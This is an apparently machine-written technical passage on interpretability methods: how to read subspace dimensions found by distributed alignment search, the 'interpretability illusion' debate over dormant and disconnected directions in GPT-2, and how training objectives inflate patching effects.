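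In some of the 100 sampled runs, the boundaries shrank until the variable had no coordinates left, and Wu and colleagues count these as sites where they found no alignment. In the other runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the state, or about 205 to 410 dimensions, and the IIA stayed stable as the subspaces shrank. If Wu and colleagues read these percentages off their plot's scale, on which 1 stands for half the state, the true widths are half as large.

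A few hundred dimensions is a lot for a variable such as "the amount is above the lower limit", which is either true or false. The learned width is probably not a minimum. The objective Wu and colleagues give penalizes error in the output but not width, so there is little pressure to narrow the subspace once a swap works. They also forced all variables in a causal model to have the same width, so a variable that needs few dimensions gets as many as one that needs more. The learned width is safer to read as an upper bound, and running ordinary DAS with smaller values of k can show how far below it the minimum lies.

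### Random subspaces of the same size

A subspace's score is only informative next to the score of a random subspace with the same k, because random subspaces do better as k grows. Suppose again that base and source differ by an amount δ along one direction **a**, and that later layers respond only to the position along **a**. Swapping the subspace with matrix P moves that position by

δ ‖Pᵀ**a**‖²,

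where ‖Pᵀ**a**‖² is the part of **a**'s squared length that lies inside the subspace. For a random subspace this part is k/d on average, because the squared length of 1 is spread evenly, on average, over d random axes and the swap covers k of them. In a state of 2,048 numbers, one random direction moves the position by 0.05% of δ. A random subspace with 1,024 dimensions moves it by half, which may well be enough to change an answer.

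Results from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, fit this calculation. They looked for the subspace that language models use in a reverse dictionary task, where the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and must supply the word. In Qwen2.5-3B, their method selected 1,537 of 2,048 dimensions, and random subspaces of that size often had as much effect. By the formula above, a random subspace that large makes 75% of any change. In Llama-3.1 70B, the method selected 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions, for which the formula gives 14%, and the selected subspace did far better than random ones.

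The baseline needs to match the learned subspace in everything except its direction. Wu and colleagues do this in Alpaca by keeping the learned boundaries and replacing only the rotation. At one site in layer 10, the IIA for the causal model with two boundaries fell from 0.83 to 0.53. But in the Qwen2.5-3B sweep, the random subspace has one dimension even where the learned one has 16. This probably matters little, since 16 dimensions are less than 1% of the state.

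*One mechanism for many mental spaces* attributes the random-direction baseline of 0.583 to the painting's color leaking into the answer through any direction. But an ordinary swap along one random direction barely changes the state, so it would also help to know how often the model names the painting's color with no swap. The baseline was lower in another of the study's experiments, where random eight-dimensional subspaces scored 0.28 to 0.38.

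### What the dimension depends on besides the mechanism

The number of values a variable can take affects how many directions it needs. In the simplest case, the state is the sum of a part **c**, which has nothing to do with the variable, and a vector **u**ᵥ for the variable's current value v:

**h** = **c** + **u**ᵥ.

A swap that changes the value from v to w has to add **u**_w − **u**ᵥ. With m possible values, every such difference is a combination of the m − 1 vectors **u**₂ − **u**₁, **u**₃ − **u**₁ and so on up to **u**_m − **u**₁. So m − 1 directions are always enough, and if the vectors are independent, all m − 1 are needed. The same limit capped the subspace for eleven languages at ten dimensions.

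Many variables need fewer than m − 1 dimensions. A network could place numbers along a line, which takes one dimension however many numbers there are, or place the twelve months around a circle, which takes two. A variable may need more than m − 1 if the vector for a value also changes with the context.

This limit helps interpret the sweep on Qwen2.5-3B. The prompts used four colors, so a subspace that carried the color itself could need three directions, while one that only selected between reality and the painting could work with one. To distinguish these cases, the experimenters used sources whose painting had a different color from the base's. After the swap, the model tended to name the color of the base's painting, and it named the source's color at a rate of at most 0.13. The subspace therefore seems to select a context rather than carry a color, and the extra directions in the weakest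 run do not serve to distinguish the four colors.

The choice of test pairs can change the measured dimension even when the network stays the same. For prompts about paintings, Pythia-2.8b needed only one direction for a perfect score. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* then tested whether a subspace trained on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, also worked on others, such as beliefs and the past. On that test, Pythia's score dropped by 0.22 with two dimensions, while four did nearly as well as eight. One direction is therefore enough to control one kind of context in this model, but a subspace that works across several kinds needs about four.

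Cho and colleagues' results also vary with the data, although the relevant sweeps involve no interventions. On Qwen2-7B, the best number of dimensions for a classifier was 2, 3 or 5 on three question sets other than TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, it was 5 in one analysis and 12 in another with slightly different settings. In the second analysis, the scores for 8 and 12 dimensions differed by only 0.005, which also suggests that the position of a peak is a poor measurement.

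Whether a given k is large enough also depends on the layer. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda et al., 2026) used subspaces of the same size at every layer of Qwen3-4B-Base to study questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" In one run the IIA was 0.876 at layer 8 and 0.945 at layer 16, so with a threshold of 0.9 the same k would be too small at layer 8 but large enough at layer 16. At layer 20, the IIA ranged from 0.917 to 0.955 across three random seeds, so a sweep on this task couldn't reliably separate two values of k whose scores differ by less than about 0.04.

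### Minimums and settings

The dimension reported in a paper may be a finding or a setting that the experimenters chose in order to study something else. Sasaki and colleagues wanted to know which causal model best describes how language models compare quantities. The causal model that fit best has two variables, the difference between the two numerals and the difference between the two units. The alternatives include one that converts both quantities to a common scale and one with a separate variable for each numeral and each unit.

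Sasaki and colleagues gave each causal model 1,024 dimensions, 40% of the state, divided evenly among its variables. A fixed size is reasonable for ranking the models as long as the ranking doesn't depend on it, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the main comparison with totals of 256, 512 and 2,048. The even division puts the four-variable model at a disadvantage, because each of its variables gets half as many dimensions as in a two-variable model. But the difference model with 1,024 dimensions still beat the four-variable model with 2,048, which gives each variable in both models 512. Random rotations scored about 0.5, which is chance.

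All this supports their ranking of causal models but provides almost no information about size. Their smallest subspaces for the difference model had 128 dimensions per variable, but the difference between two numbers might need only one.

Xu and colleagues used generalized canonical correlation analysis instead of DAS. This method finds directions along which the states at different layers vary together, in this case from layer 38 to layer 79 of Llama-3.1 70B. They set the number of dimensions at 1,180 using a permutation test, which estimates how much agreement would arise by chance. Five runs gave between 1,176 and 1,181 dimensions.

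When Xu and colleagues gave the model the wrong description and restored only the original contents of the 1,180-dimensional subspace, they recovered up to 98% of the correct word's lost log-probability. Smaller subspaces also worked, and the effect of restoring them kept increasing with size across the range tested, from 64 to 2,048 dimensions. They preferred 1,180 because the largest subspace was less consistent across layers and contexts. In another test, where they kept only the subspace and deleted the rest of the state, 1,180 dimensions did about as well as 2,048.

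The number is best read as an estimate of how much structure the later layers share. It is also less surprising given that the task draws on 1,854 concepts, because a variable with that many values could need up to 1,853 directions.

| Study | Dimensions | How the number came about | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One mechanism for many mental spaces* | 1 to 4 | Sweep with swaps in the running model | Smallest size that works, among those tried |
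| Cho and colleagues | 1 to 5 | Highest score in a sweep on stored activations | Best size for a classifier |
| Wu and colleagues | About 205 to 410 | Learned boundary | Upper bound |
| Xu and colleagues | 1,180 | Permutation test | Structure that layers share |
| Sasaki and colleagues | 1,024 in total | Fixed in advance | Nothing about size |

Only the first row gives a minimum for a mechanism. Nobody looked for the smallest subspace that can compare quantities, so we cannot conclude from the table that choosing between contexts takes a few dimensions while comparing quantities takes a thousand.

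### What to report with a dimension

A reader can interpret a reported dimension if the paper gives:

- the variable, and how many values it takes in the test pairs
- the layer and token position, and the width d of the state there
- every k the experimenters tried, and the threshold, including whether they set it before the sweep
- the score at each k on new pairs, with the number of pairs and the spread over random seeds
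- the score of random subspaces with the same k, and the score with no swap
- whether the swap had to change the network's own output or a classifier's prediction
- whether k is the smallest size that worked, a learned width or a fixed setting

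## Checking whether the subspace activates a pathway the network does not use

A subspace can lie in a part of the network that plays no role in the behavior, even if it changes the output as the causal model predicts, does so on new prompts, and beats random subspaces of the same size. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen. Swapping one direction mixes two states into a third that no input would produce, and this third state can send a signal through a pathway that normally carries none. The paper calls this an interpretability illusion, a name that the developers of DAS reject. The problem matters for measuring size because the search can return a dimension of 1 at a site that has no mechanism.

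### Disconnected and dormant directions

A swap along a direction changes the output only if two conditions hold. The base and the source must have different positions along the direction, since otherwise the swap does nothing. Later layers must also respond to a change along it. A direction that the network uses to carry a variable meets both conditions, but so can a mixture of two directions that each meet only one:

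- A disconnected direction differs between inputs, but nothing later in the network reads it. Setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged.
- A dormant direction has about the same value on all normal inputs, so swapping it does almost nothing. Later layers would respond if something pushed it to an unusual value.

Let **u** be a disconnected direction and **w** a dormant one, both unit vectors and perpendicular to each other, and let **v** = (**u** + **w**)/√2. Suppose that the source and the base differ by δ along **u** and are equal along **w**. They then differ by δ/√2 along **v**, so the swap adds (δ/√2)**v** to the base state, which is a change of δ/2 along **u** and δ/2 along **w**. Only the change along **w** affects later layers, and normal inputs do not vary the state in that direction.

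Makelov and colleagues also prove that an equal mixture moves the activation furthest along the dormant direction. If **v** makes an angle α with **u**, the swap moves the activation by δ cos α sin α along that direction, which is largest at 45 degrees.

### A network with three hidden units

The smallest example from Makelov and colleagues is a network that copies its input. It takes a number x, multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, and combines these with the weights (0, 2, 1):

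h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Unit 1 is disconnected because its output weight is zero. Unit 2 is dormant because it is zero for every input, although a nonzero value would change the output. Unit 3 carries the signal. The table shows the results for x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, where the causal model predicts 5.

| What is swapped | Hidden state afterward | Output |
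|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The base has a value of 1/√2 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, and the source has a value of 5/√2. Replacing the base's value with the source's adds 2 to both unit 1 and unit 2, so the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap produces the source's output for any base x and source x′, since 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The direction therefore has an IIA of 100%, just like unit 3, even though unit 3 still holds the base's value after the swap.

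In the last row, swapping the whole plane of units 1 and 2 has no effect, even though the plane contains the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. This is a useful symptom of an unused pathway, because if that direction carried the variable by itself, adding an irrelevant direction to the subspace would not remove the effect of the swap.

### The indirect object task

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model, using a task called indirect object identification. In one example, the prompt mentions that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 Small ranks the correct name above the repeated one in about 99% of prompts.

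Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads responsible. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) detect whether the repeated name came first or second and write a signal to the residual stream at the last token. Heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The position of the repeated name has only two values, so one direction should be enough to carry it.

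Makelov and colleagues trained one-dimensional DAS subspaces at the last token, in the residual stream after layer 8 and in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP. Both sites lie between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP. In the test, the base and source prompts differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful swap makes the model wrongly give the repeated name. The test prompts used a sentence template, names, objects and places that were not in the training data.

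The main score is the decrease in the model's preference for the right name. If D is the difference between the two names' scores before the network converts them to probabilities, then

decrease = 1 − D(after the swap) / D(before the swap).

A swap scores 0% if it has no effect, 100% if it removes the model's preference for the correct name, and above 100% if it makes the model prefer the wrong name. IIA here is the share of swaps after which the model outputs the wrong name.

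| What is swapped | Decrease in preference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unread part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens the preference for the right name, but swapping one direction inside it removes almost half of that preference. On an average prompt, the odds start at about 33 to 1 in favor of the right name, and a 46.7% decrease in the preference would reduce them to between 6 and 7 to 1.

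The readable part of the MLP direction is what remains after removing everything that the layer's output matrix ignores. To see why this matters, write the direction as **v** = **n** + **r**, where **n** is the unread part and **r** the readable part, and let **Δ** be the difference between the source and base states. With W as the output matrix, W**n** = 0, so the swap changes what the layer writes by

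(**Δ**·**n** + **Δ**·**r**) W**r**.

If the layer carried the variable in a form that later layers read, **Δ**·**r** should account for most of this change. For the MLP direction, most of the effect disappears when only **r** is swapped, so the effect depended mainly on **Δ**·**n**, a difference that the layer never passes on. The readable part of the direction has a length of about 0.75 and the unread part about 0.65, close to the equal mixture the theory predicts.

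The residual-stream direction behaves differently. Every direction in the stream is read by some later component, so Makelov and colleagues used a stand-in for the readable part, the 192 of 768 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads use to decide where to attend. Restricting the swap to those dimensions barely reduces its effect. They also calculated, without any search, the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Among the components that write to the stream, only the heads known to send the position signal write differently along the DAS direction for the two name orders. Swapping along this direction still has a larger effect than swapping the whole stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace this kind of excess largely to the training objective.

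### Why an MLP layer has room for this

The MLP in layer 8 has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream only 768 numbers wide, so at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on what it writes. The neurons take their input from the stream, which already contains the position signal. The signal therefore also appears in those dimensions, which provides the disconnected direction.

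The output matrix has full rank, so some combination of neurons could write any given direction to the stream, including the one that the name-copying heads read. If the layer doesn't normally write that direction, the combination is dormant. Both conditions for the illusion hold whether or not the MLP learned anything about the task, so Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion in most MLP layers between two components that pass a variable through the stream.

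They tested this by replacing the layer's weights with random ones of a similar scale. They trained a direction on the random layer's neurons and added the resulting change in that layer's output to the real layer's output. This direction reduced the preference for the right name even more than the direction found in the real MLP. Random weights contain no mechanism for identifying indirect objects, so finding a direction with this effect is not evidence that the real layer contains such a mechanism.

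The effect also occurs in subspaces with many dimensions. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP gave a decrease of 62% and an IIA of 13%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of its 100 directions into a readable and an unread part and swapped the 200-dimensional subspace that contains all the parts. The decrease fell to 17% and the IIA to 2%. As in the three-unit network, a subspace twice as large that contained the first had much less effect. The same procedure on a 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream left the decrease about the same, at 190% before and 200% after.

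Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. Swapping in the value of one MLP direction from a prompt about the Colosseum could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". Swapping only the readable part, or the whole MLP activation, had almost no such effect. This could explain why a method that changes a stored fact by editing one layer's weights also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They show that such an edit is closely related to changing a single direction, so it too can create a route instead of altering an existing one.

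### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the test, the evidence from GPT-2 and the word "illusion".

Their objection to the test uses the three-unit network. Everyone accepts that unit 3, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so this direction splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that doesn't, (0, −0.4, 0.8). With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping unit 3 raises the output from 1 to 5, while their calculation for the first part alone gives 1.8. By that calculation, the direction loses 80% of its effect and would count as an illusion under the test.

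The 80% depends on a detail of the calculation. The readable part is only 0.45 long, and Wu and colleagues leave it at that length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1. After lengthening it to 1, the swap gives the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. (A footnote in the reply states that lengthening would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss.)

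The test still fails in this network after the correction, because the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes as well. With a single output, the network has only one readable direction, and the readable part of every other direction lies along it. Without the lengthening, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the accepted one, so the test can't pick out unit 3 either way. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 readable dimensions, so the test has more to distinguish there, but the toy network doesn't support using the test as a definition.

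Wu and colleagues argue more generally that a faithful representation will often have a part that later layers do not read. A network's inputs usually produce activations that cover only some directions in the activation space, and there is no reason to expect those to exclude the directions that later layers do not read. Wu and colleagues regard combinations of read and unread directions as facts about distributed representations, which interpretability methods should discover.

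Their second objection is that the effect is too small. GPT-2 Small answers about 92% of these prompts correctly, and swapping the MLP direction changes the answer in 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the decrease in preference can mislead, since moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a decrease of about 50%. The example is correct, but here the model starts with a strong preference and loses almost half of it. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size is significant for one component, because several heads normally contribute to the answer and swapping just one of them may not change it either.

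The reply is more convincing on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction with thousands of adjustable entries can easily fit one pair, and the causal model it supports, "return the source's answer", is true of any network that answers. The experiment shows that a swap can force an answer through an MLP, but not that a search with many training pairs and a separate test set would give a misleading result.

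Wu and colleagues also repeated the indirect object experiment, and their measurements agree with the originals. One direction has an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's neurons. In the MLP's input and output, IIA is 0% in every layer. Layer 8's attention accounts for much of the signal, since IIA is 11% in the stream before the layer, 48% in the attention output and 69% in the stream after the layer. Boundless DAS, the variant that learns the subspace's width, reaches only 1% in the MLP's neurons.

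### Whether a direction is illusory depends on the coordinates

Makelov and colleagues raise a difficulty with their own example. They rotate the hidden layer of the three-unit network so that its axes are

**d**₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2
**d**₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
**d**₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

Along these axes, the state for input x is (0.71x, −1.22x, 0), and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). The network still copies x, but the illusory direction **d**₁ now carries the signal, while **d**₂ is disconnected and **d**₃ is dormant. The original unit 3 equals −0.82**d**₂ + 0.58**d**₃, so it is now a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. The network's arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either description.

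The argument against the MLP direction in GPT-2 therefore depends on the architecture. A rotation that made this direction look like the accepted one would have to mix the MLP's neurons with activations from other components. Makelov and colleagues consider this a worse description because heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work. Even a rotation within the MLP would need justification, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The toy network has no nonlinearity and only one hidden layer, so neither objection applies to it.

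The same facts can also be described another way: the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the position signal but have opposite effects, so that the layer as a whole contributes nothing. In the toy network, swapping (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4 and swapping (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, so swapping both leaves it unchanged. No experiment on the toy network could rule this description out. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible for real networks because such directions also appear with random weights, and because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need to contain a pair that cancels almost exactly.

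The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 than the titles of their papers suggest. Makelov and colleagues show that a direction's effect on the output doesn't establish that it carries the variable in a normal run. Wu and colleagues show that a direction can have a large unread part without being spurious, so splitting it into readable and unread parts can give reason to suspect that it is spurious but can't settle whether it is. Neither group would report the MLP direction as the place where GPT-2 Small represents name position, Makelov and colleagues because normal runs don't use it and Wu and colleagues because its IIA is too low.

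### Harmless and harmful departures from normal activations

Normal inputs don't change the network's state along a dormant direction, so a swap that does must produce an abnormal state. Not every abnormal state is a problem, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines which ones are.

Abnormal states are hard to avoid. Suppose the normal states for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius r centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from a state at (r, 0) and the second from a state at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from its center. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes contains every state made by combining coordinates this way. They also found, for three common methods, including boundless DAS on the price task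 from the Alpaca study, that the distance between normal and altered states was larger than the distance between two sets of normal states.

They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on normal inputs of the relevant kind but affects the behavior after the intervention. In one of their examples, a network answers "A" if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. On normal A inputs, either the first or the second unit is active and the third never is. Adding the average difference between A and B states to one B input makes the network answer "A", but only through the third unit. On another B input, the same edit produces the same answer through the first unit, as in a normal run, so you can't tell from the answer alone which unit produced it.

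A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experimenter's prompts don't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend this network with a third answer, C. The edited state still gives "A" in some contexts, but in others it gives "C", which no normal input would produce there. A swap with perfect IIA on one set of prompts could fail this way on another.

Whether a departure from the normal state is a problem depends on the claim being made. In the copying network, the normal state for an input of 5 is (5, 0, 5). Swapping unit 3 produces (1, 0, 5), and swapping the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 produces (3, 2, 1). Both differences from the normal state cancel at the output, so neither undermines a claim about what the output weights compute as a whole. Only the second swap activates unit 2, which matters if the claim is about which unit carries the signal.

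Grant and colleagues propose a change to the training that keeps swapped states closer to normal ones. For each swap, they collect normal states whose variables have the values that the swapped state is supposed to have, and average them. With **ĥ** as the swapped state and **c** as that average, the added loss is

½‖**ĥ** − **c**‖² − ½ cos(**ĥ**, **c**),

where cos is the cosine similarity. They multiply it by an adjustable weight and add it to the usual DAS loss. In the copying network with a source of 5, **c** would be (5, 0, 5). The direction that reaches it exactly is (1, 0, 1)/√2, which is neither unit 3 nor the illusory direction but the one along which normal states actually vary.

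On the price task, giving the new loss a small weight reduced the distance from normal states without lowering the IIA. Grant and colleagues also tested a modified version of the loss on artificial data with two known variables. Replacing the usual loss with this version reduced the distance along those variables from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 0.99. It also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on such classes.

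This is encouraging, but the transfer results come from small synthetic networks. The method also needs normal examples of every combination of values, and Grant and colleagues had to generate these examples specially for the price task. They stress that a smaller distance lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but does not rule one out, because even a short step along a sensitive dormant direction may change an answer.

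### Tests to run

No single test settles whether a subspace uses a normal pathway, but several together can make a strong case.

1. **Swap the whole component.** If one direction in an MLP has a large effect and the whole MLP has none, the direction needs an explanation. A large effect for the whole component doesn't clear the direction, because another part of the component may be responsible, as unit 3 is in the copying network. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* also warns that patching a single site cannot detect some of the ways in which several sites combine.
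2. **Remove what the next layer ignores.** In an MLP, split the direction using the output matrix and swap the readable part at length 1. For a larger subspace, split each direction and swap all the parts together. A large drop is a reason for suspicion.
3. **Repeat the search with random weights in the layer.** If the result is about as good, the search is responding to the layer's position in the network and not to anything the layer learned.
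4. **Search the residual stream at the same depth.** Every earlier contribution at that token position passes through the stream, so no earlier component can bypass the site. Makelov and colleagues recommend bottlenecks like this one for DAS in general.
5. **Identify what writes to the direction and what reads it.** In a normal run, some component should write different values along it for different values of the variable, and a later component should respond to them.
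6. **Compare swapped states with normal ones.** Check for neurons that become active only after the swap, and repeat the swap in other contexts. Grant and colleagues suggest isolating the part of a swapped state that nearby normal states can't account for, adding it to other normal states, and checking whether their outputs change.

Tests 2 and 5 are more informative when they use interventions. As with probes, a clear difference in activations between two groups of prompts is only weak evidence that the network uses that difference.

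Researchers can also choose subspaces without using their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the activations into subspaces that share as little information as possible, and only then swaps them. The reasoning is that an illusory direction shares a lot of information with the rest of the state, so the method would not separate the two.

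### A small dimension where there is no mechanism

The usual checks on a dimension don't catch the illusion. The MLP direction in GPT-2 Small works on new names and a new template, so it isn't overfitted. It would easily beat a random direction. A sweep over k would look normal too, since the preference falls by 46.7% with one dimension and by 62% with 100. A researcher who measured size by this decrease could report that most of the MLP's contribution to the task is one-dimensional, although the MLP makes no significant contribution.

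The dimension is small because the variable has two values. One disconnected direction is enough to tell the two name orders apart, and one dormant direction to influence the later heads. The same would be true at any MLP that the signal passes in the stream. Searching all of them could turn up a one-dimensional "mechanism" at several layers, and the apparent total size would grow with the number of layers searched.

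Requiring a high IIA would have prevented the mistake here, because 4.2% is far below any reasonable threshold. But when several components contribute to the same function, each may be unable to change the answer alone, so a strict threshold would exclude real contributors along with the illusory one. Measuring size at a bottleneck avoids having to choose between a strict threshold and a loose one.

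The dimension of 1 is much better supported in the residual stream after layer 8, where the direction found passes the tests that the MLP direction fails. This dimension describes the signal at that point, not the number of components that produce it. When Wu and colleagues searched the heads of layer 8 one at a time, the IIA was 0% for every head. It was still below 20% when they searched heads 6 and 10 together, the two whose removal did the most damage. They concluded that all twelve heads in the layer help to carry the one-dimensional signal.

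## Checking whether the effect comes from the network or from the training

Swapping one direction of a network's state sometimes changes the output more than swapping the whole state. This happened with the residual-stream direction for name position in GPT-2 Small, and it is common in published DAS results. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks by Arora and colleagues, DAS scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size.

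Swapping a part can have a larger effect than swapping the whole, so the effect of a swap doesn't measure how much of a mechanism the swapped part contains. Tanyel and Ayvaz call the difference between the two effects the excess, and ask whether it comes from the network or from the training that found the direction. The answer matters for measuring a mechanism's size because researchers choose k, the number of directions, by checking how large an effect k directions have. If training inflates the effect, a k that is too small can look sufficient.

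### Whole-state patching as the reference

Whole-state patching involves no training, so training can't be responsible for its effect. This is why Tanyel and Ayvaz use it as the reference. They measure effects on z, the score of the source's answer minus the score of the base's answer. The total effect, T, is the change in z when the source replaces the entire input. At two kinds of site, whole-state patching has an effect of exactly T, because the input can only influence the output through the site:

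- all token positions of one layer together, if the two prompts have the same length
- the last layer's state at the last token, from which the network computes its answer (the "final state" below)

A learned direction with an effect above T at one of these sites moves the output further than the source input does.

At most sites, the reference is the measured effect of whole-state patching, G, rather than T. When an experimenter patches one token position in a middle layer, later layers still use the base's values at the other positions, so G can differ from T. G is often well below T, but it can also be higher. In Pythia-410m, patching two words of a movie review at layer 14 gave 120% of T.

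The comparison suits tasks like subject-verb agreement, where the causal model gives the source's answer after the swap, but not the carried 1 in addition, where a learned subspace should do better than whole-state patching.

### Why one direction can exceed the whole state

Let **Δ** again be the source's state minus the base's, and let **w** be the gradient of z, which lists how much z changes per unit of change in each entry of the state. To first order, meaning for changes small enough that the gradient stays about the same, adding a vector **v** to the state changes z by **w**·**v**. Whole-state patching adds **Δ**, so its effect is **w**·**Δ**. Swapping one direction **a** of length 1 adds (**a**·**Δ**)**a**, so its effect is

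(**w**·**a**)(**a**·**Δ**).

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to the direction, and the second is how much the two inputs differ along it.

Now take d perpendicular directions **a**₁, …, **a**_d that together span the whole state. Since **w** is the sum of its components (**w**·**a**ᵢ)**a**ᵢ,

Σ (**w**·**a**ᵢ)(**a**ᵢ·**Δ**) = **w**·**Δ**.

For any choice of directions, the effects of the separate directions add up to the effect of the whole state. But a direction's effect is negative if its two factors have opposite signs. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state, and this happens exactly when the effects of the remaining directions add up to less than zero.

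Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two dimensions, where **Δ** = (1, 0) and **w** = (1, 1).

| What is swapped | Change to the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.207 |
| Direction (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.207 |

The inputs differ only in the first coordinate, so swapping the direction (1, 0) has the same effect as swapping the whole state. The third row shows the direction with the largest possible effect. Swapping it also moves the second coordinate by 0.35, although the inputs do not differ there, and the output responds to that change. Swapping the last direction moves the second coordinate back by the same amount. Its negative effect comes from undoing the change that the other swap introduced, not from an opposing mechanism in the network.

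With **w** = (0, 1), patching the whole state has no effect, while patching along the best direction has an effect of 0.5. This direction combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one, as in the illusion found in GPT-2's MLP. The same geometry can therefore produce both that illusion and an ordinary excess.

For a single pair, the best direction lies halfway between **Δ** and **w**. If the angle between them is θ, and θ is less than 90 degrees, its effect divided by that of the whole state is

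½(1 + 1/cos θ),

which is 1.21 at 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.38 at 80 degrees. The same formula holds for the average over many pairs if the output responds to the same direction in all of them.

### How the objective selects a direction

The network and the inputs determine the range of effects that a direction can have. The position of the trained direction's effect within this range depends on the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes.

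An effect-seeking objective keeps improving as the effect grows. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, behaves almost this way. With only two possible answers, raising z from 2 to 5 lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.007, even though the network already gives the desired answer at 2. A target-aimed objective is lowest when the effect equals a chosen value T. For example, the squared difference between the swap's effect and T penalizes overshooting and undershooting equally.

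Other methods choose a direction without using the effect. One takes the difference between the average states for singular and plural subjects. If all pairs change the state along a single direction, this method finds that direction, and patching along it has the same effect as patching the whole state.

### Results just before the output

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested these predictions on 90 tasks covering grammar, sentiment, facts and indirect objects, in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They trained single directions at the final state, where the reference is exactly T. Training started from the same three initial directions for each objective, so the runs differed only in the loss. They kept the 1,168 combinations of model and task that had enough test pairs and a clearly positive total effect.

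With cross-entropy, the DAS effect exceeded T in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases, and the median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. With squared error, the effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%. A third loss, which compares the output distribution after the swap with the source's, gave median effects between 0.91 and 1.06 times T. Training for ten passes over the data instead of one gave about the same cross-entropy results, so unfinished training doesn't explain them.

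The geometry also predicts how large the effect can get. In tasks where every pair contrasts the same two answers, the median angle between the average change of state and the direction read by the output was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times T. Measured separately for each task before any training, the angle predicted the largest effect of any single direction to within a median of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model. (These figures leave out Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its output scores and fits the first-order account less well.)

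Two other explanations seemed possible. Some prompts might change a second feature that works against the first and lowers T. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, for example, the source may differ from the base in the noun as well as in its number. But on new pairs that change only the number, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases. The training might also have overfit to its prompts, but the excess remained on new prompts in all 13 cases of a two-name indirect object task, and in 223 of the 224 cases on factual prompts where an excess was possible. But a shift that is the same for every prompt passes a held-out test as well as a real representation does. The excess often disappeared when the test used a different grammatical construction, mostly because no single trained direction could then exceed T.

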